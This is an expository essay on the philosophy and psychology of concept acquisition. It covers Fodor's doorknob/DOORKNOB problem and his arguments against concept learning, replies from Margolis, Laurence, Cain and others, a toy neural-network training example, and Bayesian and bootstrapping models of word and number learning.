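# How learning ties concepts to the right properties: evidential, causal and selection-based accounts

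## Why experience with doorknobs produces a concept of doorknobs

People usually acquire the concept of a doorknob from experience with doorknobs, and the concept then applies to doorknobs. In *Concepts: Where Cognitive Science Went Wrong* (1998), the American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that this fact needs an explanation and that a good one is surprisingly hard to find. He called the difficulty the doorknob/DOORKNOB problem. People also tend to get their concept of a dog from dogs and their concept of red from red things. The matching problem is the general question of why a concept typically comes from experience with the things it applies to. It concerns both philosophers of mind and psychologists who study learning, and a version of it arises when someone trains an artificial neural network on photographs and wants to know what the network has learned.

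Stainton and Viger (2000), who reviewed Fodor's book, ask why the concept of doorknobs should come from experience with doorknobs rather than with kosher dill pickles. They admit that the question may sound outrageous, because doorknobs seem the obvious source, but they think it is pressing given the rest of Fodor's view. For Fodor, a word-sized concept such as DOORKNOB has no parts, so it contains neither a definition nor a mental picture. If it were a mental picture, its origin would hardly be puzzling, because a picture of a doorknob has to get its details from somewhere. But Fodor holds that DOORKNOB is a concept of doorknobs because it has a lawful connection to them, and such connections can arise in many ways. A smoke alarm, for example, responds to smoke from the first day because of how the factory wired it, not because its parts were exposed to smoke.

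Fodor thought a mind could get its connection to doorknobs in an equally roundabout way. In a 2008 passage that Margolis and Laurence (2011) quote at length in *Learning Matters*, he allows that a person might acquire a concept through surgery, from a pill, or by hitting their head on something hard. Antony (2020), in *Not rational, but not brutely causal either*, develops this into two cases. In the first, a parent points to a doorknob and tells a toddler what it is, and the toddler forms DOORKNOB. In the second, a toddler bumps their head on the top bunk, and the bump jiggles the brain in a way that also produces DOORKNOB. If both are possible, we need to explain why children so often acquire concepts in the first way and, as far as anyone knows, never in the second.

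The match between a concept and the experience that produces it has exceptions. *How to Acquire a Concept* (Margolis 1998) mentions that people can also acquire concepts from pictures, stories and books, and can have concepts of things they could never have met. *The Concept Concept* (Keil and Wilson 2000) suggests that someone could acquire RED without ever seeing a red object, from a bright light shining on closed eyelids. If anything, these exceptions show that the match needs explaining, because there would be nothing to explain if a concept had to come from its instances by definition.

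### Terms, and three separate questions

A concept, as the term is used here, is a mental representation, the size of a single word or larger, that can recur in many thoughts. The same concept occurs in the thought that the doorknob is loose and in the thought that doorknobs carry germs. Some philosophers, though not Fodor or most psychologists, use the word for abstract objects that exist outside anyone's head. Capitals mark the name of a concept, as in DOORKNOB.

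The property is what the concept picks out, in this case being a doorknob. The extension is the set of all things that have the property, in this case all doorknobs. Two different properties can have the same extension. In a standard philosophical example, the animals with hearts are the same animals as those with kidneys, but thinking that an animal has a heart is different from thinking that it has kidneys. Content is what a mental or internal state represents, and it determines when the state is correct or mistaken. If the content is *doorknob*, a person who applies the state to a cupboard handle has made a mistake.

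With these words in hand it is possible to pull apart three questions that people often run together.

One question, about content, is what makes a state represent one property and not another. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the question is what makes a thought about horses a thought about horses and not sheep. This question would arise even for a concept that a person had from birth.

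How a learner comes to have the mental state at all is a different question, and "acquire" is the neutral word for it. Antony explains that acquisition covers any causal process that starts in experience and ends in a new mental content, whereas learning also requires a rational relation between the experience and that content. *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (Niyogi and Snedeker, 2005) records a symposium at which Fodor relied on this distinction. He told the audience that nobody learns concepts, but that it doesn't follow that concepts are innate, since a person might acquire them in some other way.

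The matching problem is to explain why the answers to these two questions fit each other. If content depends on how a concept now connects to the world, and acquisition depends on history, then their agreement is a coincidence unless something ties them together. Margolis partly explains the agreement by arguing that if content consists in a connection to a property, then acquiring the concept means setting up whatever mechanism sustains that connection. This narrows the problem, but it doesn't explain why meeting squirrels sets up the mechanism for SQUIRREL and not the one for BEE.

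### Three kinds of answer

According to the evidential account, experience gives the learner evidence about what the concept applies to. The learner makes guesses, perhaps unconsciously, about which things belong together and keeps the guess that the examples support. Doorknobs, unlike giraffes, are good evidence about doorknobs, so it is no surprise that people learn the concept from them, just as it is no surprise that astronomers look at stars. On this view, acquiring a concept is a rational process, somewhat like doing science. Fodor regarded this answer as obvious but circular, because a learner would need the concept to form the guess.

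On a causal account, experience produces the concept by a process other than inference. Fodor's examples at the symposium were imprinting and triggering, which he borrowed from the study of animal behaviour. A newly hatched duckling follows the first large moving thing it sees because the sight sets off a change that ducklings are prone to undergo, not because it has weighed the evidence that this thing is its mother. If concepts arise in this way, the explanation of why experience with doorknobs produces the concept of doorknobs has to lie in how human minds or brains work, or in what sort of property being a doorknob is. Fodor's own proposals are explanations of this kind.

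On the selection-based account, a state represents a property because evolution or learning kept the state for the usefulness of carrying information about that property. Philosophers usually put this in terms of function, and *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes such theories as sharing the claim that contents depend, at least in part, on functions. The model is the heart, whose function is to pump blood because pumping is why hearts were kept. In the case of doorknobs, many internal states would come and go as a child deals with doors, and those that persisted would be the ones whose activity goes along with doorknobs well enough to be useful. Experience with giraffes would not preserve such a state, because the state would be of no use in dealing with them.

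The evidential account is primarily about how concepts are acquired, while the selection-based account is primarily about what determines their content. Each has to be extended before it can explain why experience with doorknobs produces a concept of doorknobs.

The word "causal" needs care because it names a position on each question. On a causal theory of content, a state represents the property to which it stands in a suitable causal or statistical relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal theories of mental content* (2010) starts from the idea that a thought is about dogs because dogs cause the representation that occurs in it. This is a claim about what activates the representation, not about how the person acquired it. Both discussions use blows to the head as examples, but in different ways. In Fodor's 2008 example, the blow creates a new concept. In the literature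 on content, a blow might activate a symbol the person already has, as a dog might, and the theorist must then explain why the symbol still means *dog*.

Someone can hold a causal view of a concept's content without holding a causal view of how it is acquired, and vice versa. Margolis adopts Fodor's causal theory of content, at least as a working assumption, but argues that children learn BEE by attending to how bees look and behave. Conversely, a philosopher could hold that people acquire DOORKNOB through a mindless trigger and that its content depends on the inferences it takes part in.

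### What an answer has to do

Any answer has to explain why the concept matches the experience that caused it, since the two could match by chance. Antony illustrates this with a second pair of toddlers, who both bump their heads and end up with the concept BUMP. One child feels the bump and forms the concept from that feeling. In the other, the bump jiggles the brain, which happens to produce BUMP but could just as well have produced any other concept. Cause and content match equally well in both children, but only the first child's concept is based on the experience. So a good account should explain why experience with doorknobs leads to DOORKNOB, and it should imply that experience with giraffes wouldn't. It also mustn't imply that every concept requires experience with the things it applies to, since some people get their concept of a proton from a textbook.

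An answer must also allow for error. Margolis describes a crumpled bag that, at night and from a certain angle, looks like a cat. Anyone who sees it in those conditions will reliably, but wrongly, think CAT. If CAT represented whatever reliably causes it, it would represent cats-or-crumpled-bags, and the thought would be correct. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, counts the handling of error among the advantages of function-based theories. Something can have a function without performing it, as a heart does when it stops pumping.

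The remaining requirement, and probably the hardest, is to choose between properties that occur together. Suppose that every doorknob a child has met was also a round, shiny thing at about chest height on a door. Does the child's concept pick out the property of being a doorknob, or the property of being a round, shiny thing in that position? A closer look would show that the bag is not a cat, but it wouldn't help here, because every example has both properties. Only new cases can separate them, such as a lever handle or a brass knob glued to a wall as a decoration.

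There is some reason to think that children actually face this choice. At the 2005 symposium, the developmental psychologist Jean Mandler argued from research on infants that broad concepts come before narrow ones. She said that a seven-month-old who looks at a dog thinks ANIMAL, and one who looks at a cup thinks CONTAINER. DOG and CUP take many more months. Her talk, as Niyogi and Snedeker record it, summarizes the research without reporting the experiments, and what an infant thinks is a matter of interpretation. But if she is right, the same dogs first produce one concept and later another. Both concepts apply to the dogs, so the principle that "people get concepts from the things they apply to" cannot be used to predict which concept a given experience will produce. The selection-based account faces its own version of this difficulty. According to PhilPapers' *teleological accounts of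 mental content*, the main objection to such theories is that they cannot assign determinate functions to mental mechanisms, and so cannot assign determinate contents.

### How a neural network learns

Artificial neural networks raise the same questions, and researchers can inspect every step of their learning. A network might be trained to sort photographs by whether they show a doorknob. Each photograph enters as a long list of numbers, which give the brightness of each colour at each point. The numbers then pass through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and uses the sum to compute its activation, the number it passes on. In a common design, the activation is the sum itself if the sum is positive, and zero otherwise. A further formula converts the last unit's sum into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the network's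 probability that the picture shows a doorknob. Activations change with every picture, but the weights change only during training, so whatever the network has learned is in the weights.

Training starts from weights that are more or less random, together with a large collection of photographs that people have already labelled. For each photograph a formula called the loss measures how badly the network did. A common choice, for a picture that does show a doorknob, is

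loss = −ln(*p*),

where *p* is the probability that the network gave to "doorknob". The loss is near zero when *p* is near 1, and it grows without limit as *p* falls towards 0. Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers it. For each weight, a computer works out how steeply the loss would change if that weight rose a little, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

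new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss.

Suppose, as a toy case, that the last unit receives only two activations, 2 from a unit that responds to round outlines and 1 from a unit that responds to metallic shine, and that the weights on them are 0.3 and −0.2. The sum is 0.4. The usual squeezing formula, 1/(1 + e^(−sum)), turns this into a probability of 0.60, and the loss is 0.51. Since the picture shows a doorknob, the slope for each weight is (0.60 − 1) times the activation, or −0.80 for the round-outline weight and −0.40 for the shine weight. With a step size of 0.1, the weights move to 0.38 and −0.16. The same photograph now gets a probability of 0.65 and a loss of 0.44. Real training repeats this across all the layers for a great many photographs, and engineers then test the network on pictures from outside the training collection.

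Parts of this procedure fit each of the three accounts. The labelled photographs look like evidence, each update is arithmetic rather than inference, and the weights that survive are the ones that kept the loss down. But both weights rose, because roundness and shine appeared together in the picture and the update credited each in proportion to its activation. If every doorknob in the collection is round and shiny and nothing else is, then a network that responds to doorknobs will have the same loss on that collection as one that responds to shiny round things. An engineer with a full log of the training run can trace how each picture changed the weights, but can't tell from the log alone whether a unit that becomes active for doorknobs represents doorknobs, shiny round things, or nothing at all.

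## Learning a concept by testing hypotheses

In the classic experiments on concept learning, psychologists showed people labelled examples and waited for them to work out the rule behind the labels. In *No more Mad-dog Concept Nativism*, Japola-DesVergnes (2013) describes such an experiment with an invented concept, FLURG. The experimenter holds up cards with coloured shapes, and the subject guesses which cards have a flurg. A yellow square is not a flurg, but a green circle is. After enough cards, the subject finds the rule that a flurg is anything green or triangular.

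The hypothesis-testing model treats all concept learning as a version of this. As Cain (2013), in *Learning, Concept Acquisition and Psychological Essentialism*, formulates it, a person learns a concept C by framing a hypothesis of the form

*x* is a C if and only if *x* is F

and confirming it. F stands for a property that the learner can already think about, such as being green or triangular. "If and only if" means that every F is a C and nothing else is, so a single card can refute the hypothesis. The green circle supports both "flurgs are the green things" and "flurgs are the green or triangular things". To decide between them, the subject has to see a triangle of some other colour.

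The model isn't limited to invented words. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, give an example from Siskind's 1996 model of how children learn vocabulary. The learner starts with a few basic concepts, among them CAUSE, GO and UP, and combines them into candidate meanings. One combination is

LIFT(*x*, *y*) = CAUSE(*x*, GO(*y*, UP)),

which means that *x* lifts *y* when *x* causes *y* to go up. The child then checks candidates like this one against the occasions on which adults say "lift". Nobody supposes that children do this consciously. Fodor thought that even most of the psychologists who accepted the model had failed to notice that they did.

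### Why doorknobs would be the right evidence

If people learned DOORKNOB by testing hypotheses, the matching problem would be nearly solved, because each doorknob would confirm a good hypothesis and might eliminate a bad one. Fodor recognized this advantage. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* quotes his 1998 remark that supposing experience merely triggers our primitive concepts won't explain why their content is related to their causes, and that "apparently only induction will".

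Japola-DesVergnes doubts that the model has this advantage. She asks why people who see doorknobs form hypotheses about doorknobs and not about cats. If that needs explaining too, the model has only moved the problem back a step. Her objection seems to me partly answerable, because a learner who came up with hypotheses at random would still reject the ones about cats, which would fit the examples badly. But testing can only choose among hypotheses that the learner has already formed. It can't explain how the right one came to be among them, and Fodor attacked the model on this point.

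### The argument of 1975

Fodor first argued against concept learning in *The Language of Thought* (1975) and added to the argument in later work. Cain sets out the classic version in roughly these steps:

1. Learning a concept C means forming and confirming a hypothesis about which property F belongs to all Cs and to nothing else.
2. To frame the hypothesis, the learner needs concepts that express the property F.
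3. If C is complex, the learner can express F with simpler concepts.
4. If C is primitive, meaning that it has no other concepts as parts, the learner can express F only by using C itself.
5. So nobody can learn a primitive concept.
6. Philosophers and linguists have failed to analyse word-sized concepts into simpler ones, which suggests that most of them are primitive.
7. So people do not learn most of their word-sized concepts.

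The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference between complex and primitive concepts with BACHELOR and RED. If BACHELOR means *unmarried adult male*, someone who has the concepts UNMARRIED, ADULT and MALE can guess that bachelors are unmarried adult males and look for evidence. For RED, the only suitable guess is that it applies to red things, and a learner who can make that guess already has RED.

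Little in the argument was new up to step 5. At the symposium that Niyogi and Snedeker record, Fodor said that empiricist philosophers from Locke onwards had accepted the point, and that Hume thought it obvious that primitive concepts are innate. The empiricists could accept this because they expected there to be few primitives. The outrage was over the claim that most concepts expressed by single words are primitive, which Fodor defended at length in a 1981 essay. At that time he assumed that a concept nobody learns must be innate, so CARBURETOR had to be innate along with RED. Rule and Piantadosi reckon that the same would apply to nearly all of the more than 1.4 million entries in the English Wiktionary, and to the words that future inventions will need. Philosophers call this position radical concept nativism. It still gives experience a role, since a person might never think about carburetors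 without encountering one, but the encounter would only activate a concept that was already there.

The 1975 book also contains the more general claim that learning can never increase what a mind can express. Rule and Piantadosi compare this with programming, where no program written in Python lets Python express something it couldn't express before. Likewise, a learner who builds hypotheses out of existing concepts doesn't become able to express anything new.

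Complex concepts were the exception, and in the 1981 essay Fodor suggested how someone might really learn one. At first, the concept might be available only as a hypothesis to test, and not for memory, reasoning or perception. Once the evidence had confirmed the hypothesis, the concept could be used for those too.

### The argument of 2008

By the 2005 symposium, Fodor had come to dislike his old argument, though he still thought it was sound. Most of his critics had attacked the premise that word-sized concepts are primitive, and he now believed he didn't need that premise.

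In his revised argument, Fodor supposes that BACHELOR is the concept of an unmarried man. To test the hypothesis that bachelors are unmarried men, a learner has to think about the property of being an unmarried man. But anyone who can think about a property has a concept of it. So the learner already has BACHELOR before getting any evidence, whether or not the concept has parts. In *LOT 2* (2008), Fodor applies the argument to GREEN OR TRIANGULAR. The subject in the card experiment has that concept as soon as they make the right guess, so they can learn from the remaining cards only that "flurg" is a word for it.

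Fodor's new conclusion is broader than his old one because it covers complex concepts, but weaker in that he no longer inferred that unlearned concepts are innate. He explicitly rejected that inference at the symposium, and in 2008 he suggested that such concepts are acquired partly through brain processes that psychology can't describe. Margolis and Laurence report that Fodor allows in his 2008 book that there may be no innate concepts. Japola-DesVergnes nevertheless takes the book to imply that all concepts are innate.

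The argument now depends mostly on the claim that being able to think about a property is enough for having the concept. Fodor complained that psychologists usually identify having a concept with a skill, such as sorting things correctly. On their view, the subject doesn't have FLURG until they can sort the cards, so they do learn it. Fodor replied that this is backwards, because people sort flurgs by thinking about which things are flurgs. Another speaker, the psychologist Frank Keil, gave an example that supports Fodor. Keil showed pictures of a weasel and a ferret and admitted he had no idea which was which, but he believed he had both concepts.

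Deigan (2021), in *Don’t Trust Fodor’s Guide in Monte Carlo*, accepts that being able to think about a property is enough for having the concept, but finds a gap in Fodor's argument. Fodor infers that a learner who thinks of a hypothesis must already have been able to think of it. Doing something usually shows that you were able to do it, but not when you succeed largely by luck. A terrible golfer may hit a hole-in-one because the ball bounces off a tree, and someone may draw ball number 58 from a bag of 10,000, though neither has the ability to do so. Deigan points out that, on some probabilistic models of the mind, people generate their hypotheses partly at random. A learner might then hit on a thought about flurgs by luck, and gain the ability to think such thoughts only by confirming it.

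This is ingenious, but I doubt that it works for FLURG. The subject already has GREEN, OR and TRIANGULAR and knows how to combine them, so it isn't luck that they can think GREEN OR TRIANGULAR, though it may be luck that this combination comes up first. If asked to think about things that are green or triangular, they could do it straight away.

### Whether learning has to test hypotheses

Both versions of the argument depend on the premise that learning a concept means testing a hypothesis. Fodor accepted this premise mainly because learning has to differ somehow from getting a concept through surgery or a blow to the head. He thought the difference must be that learning depends on evidence, and he knew of no way for evidence to produce a concept except by confirming a hypothesis.

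Margolis and Laurence answer that plenty of learning is neither hypothesis testing nor anything like surgery. People learn a phone number by repeating it to themselves, without first guessing it and looking for confirmation. They think people can learn complex concepts just as directly. Someone who has BLACK and SWAN and sees a black swan for the first time will form BLACK SWAN immediately. A logic student can get VALID ARGUMENT from the teacher's definition. There might also be a mechanism that tracks how often two features occur together, and forms a concept of things with both features when many things have both and few have only one.

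The learner doesn't weigh evidence in any of these cases. Margolis and Laurence think it is enough that the processes have the function of producing concepts that fit the learner's surroundings, and that they do so reliably. This would solve the matching problem about as well as hypothesis testing does, since a mechanism that extracts information from doorknobs won't produce the concept GIRAFFE.

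At the symposium, Jean Mandler raised a different difficulty for the premise, which is that a newborn has hardly any concepts and so has nothing to frame a hypothesis with. She proposed that babies pay attention to how things move and redescribe what they see in a simpler form. In her account, their first concept of an animal, for instance, is of something that starts moving by itself, moves rhythmically, and responds to other things from a distance. Fodor replied that a child who divides animals into those that bark and those that don't must already have the concept BARKS, because otherwise the child couldn't notice that two dogs both bark.

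Mandler denied only that children learn their earliest concepts by testing hypotheses. She granted that they may test hypotheses later, when they divide ANIMAL into DOG and CAT. But babies still need some concepts to redescribe the world with, and she proposed about sixteen innate primitives, such as CONTAINER, CONTACT and START-OF-PATH, with perhaps thirty in all. This stock is small and doesn't include concepts like CARBURETOR, but it is still innate. Her account therefore casts doubt on the claim that most concepts are primitive, but not on the claim that primitive concepts are unlearned.

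### The dancer

Margolis and Laurence also argue that people can learn complex concepts by testing hypotheses, just as the model says. Their example is a student of Scottish country dancing who has missed the class on a dance called Maxwell's Rant. She knows all eight of its moves, and she watches from the side while her classmates practise it. Her first idea of the sequence is wrong in several places, so she keeps watching and correcting it until only one mistake is left. Then she notices that the dancers cast up before the final turn with right hands, which she had missed. Now certain, she puts together the complete sequence in her mind for the first time.

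Learning is circular in Fodor's sense only if the learner has the right hypothesis in mind while she collects the evidence for it. The dancer instead tests a series of incorrect sequences, and by the time she has the full concept, she has finished confirming. Margolis and Laurence think the same can happen with recipes, knots and chess strategies.

They admit that many cases are less tidy. Suppose that the dancer isn't certain. She puts together the right sequence, wonders whether it is right, and watches once more to check. Now the concept does come before some of the evidence. Margolis and Laurence offer three ways to deal with this, and they think that any one of them would be enough:

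- She learned the concept when she put it together, because her observations had guided her in building it. When she checks it she learns something else, namely that the concept fits the dance.
- She learned the concept when she put it together, but it counts as learning partly because of the check that came later. The philosopher Donald Davidson said something similar about a man who poisons a water supply and so kills a traveller. The killing is the pouring of the poison, although it counts as a killing only because the traveller dies later.
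- Her learning is a longer event that includes both the forming of the concept and the check. Fodor assumed that a person must finish learning a concept at the moment they acquire it, and there is no reason to accept that.

The last two replies are about when events happen, and Fodor could concede either without giving up much, since on both the dancer has the concept before she has confirmed it. The reply that her observations guided how she built the concept is more useful, because it explains why watching Maxwell's Rant gave her a concept of that dance and not some other, as any answer to the matching problem must.

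### Having a concept and being able to build it

Cain argues that the dancer has the concept slightly earlier than Margolis and Laurence say. When she spots the missing move, she has the other seven in order and is ready to slot it in, and he thinks this readiness is enough for having the concept. His more radical objection is that she had the concept before she ever saw the dance, so he isn't persuaded that she acquires it at all.

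Cain imagines someone who has often thought about aardvarks and often thought that some animal was angry, but has never combined the two. One day, watching a nature programme, they think for the first time that this is an angry aardvark. Cain asks whether they have just acquired the concept ANGRY AARDVARK. He compares the case to hearing a new sentence, such as "Hedgehogs have too many fleas to make good pets." An English speaker understands it at once, and it would be odd to claim that their English has grown. Fodor, Margolis and Laurence all take concepts to be words and phrases in an inner language, so Cain thinks they should treat a new combination of old concepts the same way. On this view, the dancer learns a fact, for example that people call this sequence Maxwell's Rant, rather than a new concept.

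One objection is that the dancer now has the sequence stored in memory, which she didn't before. Cain agrees that this is an important change, but he thinks it reflects her view that the concept is worth keeping. On Fodor's picture, having DOG only requires a symbol that occurs when dogs are present. A person doesn't have to store that symbol, just as someone who feels pain when punched doesn't have to store a pain. There seems to be no reason, then, to require storage for complex concepts.

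I think Cain has shown what follows from using "have" in a strange way. In this sense, the dancer has always had a concept of every dance that anyone could make from steps she knows, including dances nobody will ever perform. As Cain reports, Fodor himself wrote in 1981 that complex concepts are innate only in a trivial sense. Rule and Piantadosi suggest that the mistake is to treat having a concept as all or nothing. They agree that learning probably doesn't increase what people could express in principle. But because memory and time are limited, they think combining concepts almost certainly changes what people can express in practice.

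The matching problem also remains whichever way we use the word. The eight moves of Maxwell's Rant can go in 40,320 orders. If Cain is right, the dancer had a concept for each of those orders before the class began. We would still have to explain why she came away thinking of the correct one, and the explanation would still be that she watched the dance and corrected her mistakes.

Cain's argument also applies only to concepts understood as symbols in an inner language. Many psychologists think that a concept is a prototype, a stored summary of the features that things of a kind usually have, with some features weighted more than others. A person who hasn't built the summary can't use it to classify anything. Cain accepts that people learn prototypes, probably by gradual adjustment rather than by testing hypotheses.

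### Primitive concepts and the concept the learner was after

The dancer could build her concept from steps she already knew, but if ZEBRA has no parts, a child has nothing to build it from. Margolis and Laurence therefore give up hypothesis testing for primitive concepts and propose a way to learn them that doesn't require the child to guess what makes something a zebra. A child who meets zebras records how they look and move and connects this with a new mental symbol. The child also assumes that zebras share some hidden nature that explains their appearance, and is prepared to withdraw the judgment that something is a zebra after learning that it lacks that nature.

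Cain agrees that someone could learn a primitive concept this way, but he questions whether they would learn the right one. Most philosophers and psychologists, he says, expect learning to be reliable. A child wants the concept that the adults around them express by a word, the adults want the child to have it, and the child eventually acquires it. Shared concepts depend on this reliability, but Cain doubts that the assumption of a hidden nature is specific enough to make learning reliable.

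On the usual philosophical view, a liquid is water because of its microscopic structure. Cain argues that milk depends on its origin instead. If intelligent reptiles on a planet without mammals made a liquid chemically identical to cow's milk, it wouldn't be milk, because no animal had produced it to feed its young. A child who thinks "milk is that kind of stuff" therefore has to have the right sort of kind in mind. But children hear similar things about both liquids, such as that water comes from rain and taps and animals need it to live, and that milk comes from cows and cartons and young animals need it to live. Nobody tells a three-year-old that structure matters for one and origin for the other. DOG and RAT raise the same difficulty, since Cain thinks that being a dog is partly a matter of how people have bred dogs for their own purposes, while being a rat is purely biological.

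Cain leaves open what to conclude. Perhaps there is a better theory of learning. Perhaps WATER and MILK are innate but CARBURETOR isn't, since people are explicitly taught about carburetors. Or perhaps children guess, and their guesses differ, so a community shares fewer concepts than it seems to. I find the last option more believable than it sounds, partly because I'm not sure whether the reptiles' liquid is milk. If adults disagree about that, there may be no single concept for children to learn.

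Hypothesis testing can avoid circularity if the learner describes the property in other terms. In Cain's example, the learner's hypothesis is that WATER applies to all and only the liquids that share their microphysical structure with the local stuff in rain and taps. This hypothesis doesn't use WATER to describe the property, so step 4 of the 1975 argument is too strong as it stands. But the learner now needs MICROPHYSICAL STRUCTURE, which is harder to acquire than WATER. If they learned that concept by testing a hypothesis too, they needed further concepts to frame it, and eventually there must be some concepts they acquired in another way.

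Fodor didn't think that Margolis and Laurence had found another way to learn a concept. He granted that a person can acquire a concept by learning facts or theories about the things it applies to, but he denied that this amounts to learning the concept. His example was the ancient Greeks, who believed that stars were holes in the heavens and could still think about stars. A false theory had connected them to the right things, so the connection can't have depended on good evidence for the theory. Margolis and Laurence reply that a few lucky cases don't show that the ordinary case is luck, and that a child who records how zebras look is getting accurate information from zebras. That seems right, but a good toy zebra would look much the same. If the child's new symbol applies to zebras and not to toys, this is because of the assumption about hidden natures and the way the symbol is connected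 to real zebras. The child hasn't confirmed either of those by looking at zebras.

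## Bayesian concept learning and the choice of hypotheses

In the card experiment, the experimenter also showed cards without a flurg, which could refute a guess. Children learning words get much less help like this, because adults usually say what things are rather than what they aren't. Suppose someone calls a Dalmatian a "fep". The word could mean Dalmatian, dog or animal, and hearing more Dalmatians called feps won't rule out any of these. But someone who has heard four Dalmatians, and nothing else, called feps will probably suspect that the word means Dalmatian. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, explain this by supposing that learners give each hypothesis a probability instead of simply keeping or rejecting it.

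### The size principle

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis *h* after the learner has seen some examples *X*:

P(*h* | *X*) = P(*X* | *h*) × P(*h*) / P(*X*).

P(*h*), the prior, is how probable the hypothesis was before the examples. P(*X* | *h*), the likelihood, is how probable these examples would be if the hypothesis were true. P(*X*) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the results add up to 1. The result, P(*h* | *X*), is the posterior.

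To calculate the likelihood, Xu and Tenenbaum assume that the examples are random draws from the things the word applies to. If there are *K* such things, each has a 1/*K* chance of coming up, so for *n* independent draws

P(*X* | *h*) = (1/*K*)^*n*.

If any example falls outside a hypothesis, the likelihood of that hypothesis is zero. Among the hypotheses that fit all the examples, smaller ones have a higher likelihood, and their advantage grows with each new example. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle.

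In a toy world of 1,000 animals, 100 are dogs, and 10 of those dogs are Dalmatians. A learner initially considers the three meanings equally probable.

| Meaning of "fep" | Likelihood of one Dalmatian | Posterior after one Dalmatian | Posterior after three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalmatian | 1/10 | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| dog | 1/100 | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| animal | 1/1,000 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |

The 0.90 is 0.1 divided by the sum of the three likelihoods, 0.111. For three Dalmatians, the learner cubes each likelihood. To judge whether a terrier is a fep, the learner adds the posteriors of the meanings that include terriers, which gives 0.10 after one Dalmatian and 0.001 after three. "Dog" is still consistent with all three examples, but it has become improbable because three Dalmatians in a row would be a strange coincidence if the word applied to all dogs.

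The coincidence is strange only if the examples are random. If the speaker owns three Dalmatians and is introducing them, every example will be a Dalmatian whatever "fep" means, so the learner shouldn't narrow the meaning to Dalmatians.

### What adults and children do

Xu and Tenenbaum tested their theory on 22 students and then on two groups of 36 three- and four-year-olds. A puppet called Mr. Frog, who spoke another language, needed help finding the "feps". Participants saw either one example or three. The three could be all Dalmatians, different kinds of dog, or different kinds of animal, with similar sets of vegetables and vehicles. The students then picked out the other feps from photographs of 24 objects.

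The first group of children did the same with toys, but their choices were noisy. Some may have been reluctant to pick more than a few toys, and Xu and Tenenbaum suspected that the Dalmatians were unusually interesting because they came from a popular animated film. For the second group, Xu and Tenenbaum replaced the Dalmatians with terriers and asked a yes-or-no question about each of ten toys. The table gives the percentage of times that the students and the second group of children extended the word. The figures are averages over animals, vegetables and vehicles, but the table uses dogs to represent all three.

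| Examples | Students: other dogs | Students: other animals | Children: other dogs | Children: other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dog | 76 | 9 | 40 | 17 |
| Three of one breed | 16 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Three different dogs | 91 | 4 | 75 | 8 |
| Three different animals | 91 | 87 | 88 | 62 |

Both groups became much more cautious after seeing three dogs of one breed. The children in the table who saw only one toy heard it labelled three times, so they heard the word as often as the children who saw three toys. The children's greater caution after three toys counts against the theory that they just learn which features go with which word. In both conditions, the features of dogs and the features of terriers accompanied "fep" every time, so the association gives children no reason to prefer the narrower meaning.

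The prior also matters a lot. The toy learner would extend "fep" from one Dalmatian to another dog only 10% of the time, while the students did so 76% of the time. If people extend a word as often as they think it applies, the toy learner can match the students by starting with a prior for "dog" about 32 times as high as its prior for "Dalmatian". To match the children, it needs a prior only six or seven times as high. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that adults have learned to expect names for middle-sized categories such as dogs. That is plausible, but it means the size principle predicts how people's guesses change with more examples and does little to predict where they start.

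The experiments also used familiar kinds of things. Fodor could say that the children learned only which of their existing concepts goes with "fep", as he said about FLURG. Xu and Tenenbaum's model doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the learner can already tell which things fall under each hypothesis. To find out whether such a learner could gain a new concept, we need a case where it starts without the concept.

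### Number words and bootstrapping

The developmental psychologist Susan Carey thinks numbers are such a case. Carey (2004) notes that some researchers think children's ideas can't change radically, because no known learning mechanism could produce the change. She offers a process called bootstrapping as the missing mechanism.

Children learn to recite the number words up to "six" or higher before they know what the words mean. They then take about a year to learn the first three or four meanings, one at a time. A child who knows only "one" and "two" will hand over two toys when asked for two, but will grab a handful when asked for five. At about three and a half, children suddenly work out the meanings of all the other number words they can recite.

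Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012), in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, summarize Carey's explanation. A child first understands "two" through a mental model of a pair, and checks whether a set has two things by matching them one to one with the model. At this stage, the higher words on the memorized list are placeholders, with an order but no exact meaning. Eventually the child notices that moving one word along the list goes with adding one thing to the set, and infers that this holds for the rest of the list. "Five" now means one more than four, even if the child can't picture five things. Carey (2014) argues that this gives children new representational resources, and so answers Fodor's claim that learning can't increase what a mind can express.

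Piantadosi and colleagues built a computer model to show that something like this could work. Its hypotheses are short programs that take a set of things and return a number word. The programs consist of operations that a three-year-old plausibly has, such as checking whether a set has one, two or three members, removing a member, and finding the next word on the list. A program can also use recursion, which means running itself again on another set. The program for counting amounts to this:

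*If the set has one member, answer "one". Otherwise, remove a member, run this program on the rest, and answer with the next word on the list.*

Given three cups, the program removes one and then another, gets "one" for the last cup, and moves along the list to "two" and then "three".

The prior favours short programs and adds a penalty for recursion. The likelihood depends on how well a program predicts the words people use. With ten number words and the settings for the main result, a word has a likelihood of 0.775 if the program gives that word, 0.1 if it gives no answer, and 0.025 if it gives a different word. No answer is therefore better than a wrong one, so the early programs leave "five" undefined. But each correct use of "five" is about eight times as probable under the counting program as under one that stops at "three", and enough correct uses will outweigh the penalty for recursion.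 When Piantadosi and colleagues gave the model data with the word frequencies of speech to young children, it learned "one", "two" and "three" in turn and then jumped to the counting program.

The timing of the jump depends on the penalty, which Piantadosi and colleagues were free to choose. For their main result, they multiplied the prior of a recursive program by e^(−25), or about one in 70 billion. Without the penalty, the jump comes too early, roughly after "one". A wide range of penalties gives the right order of stages, but the model can't predict exactly when the jump comes.

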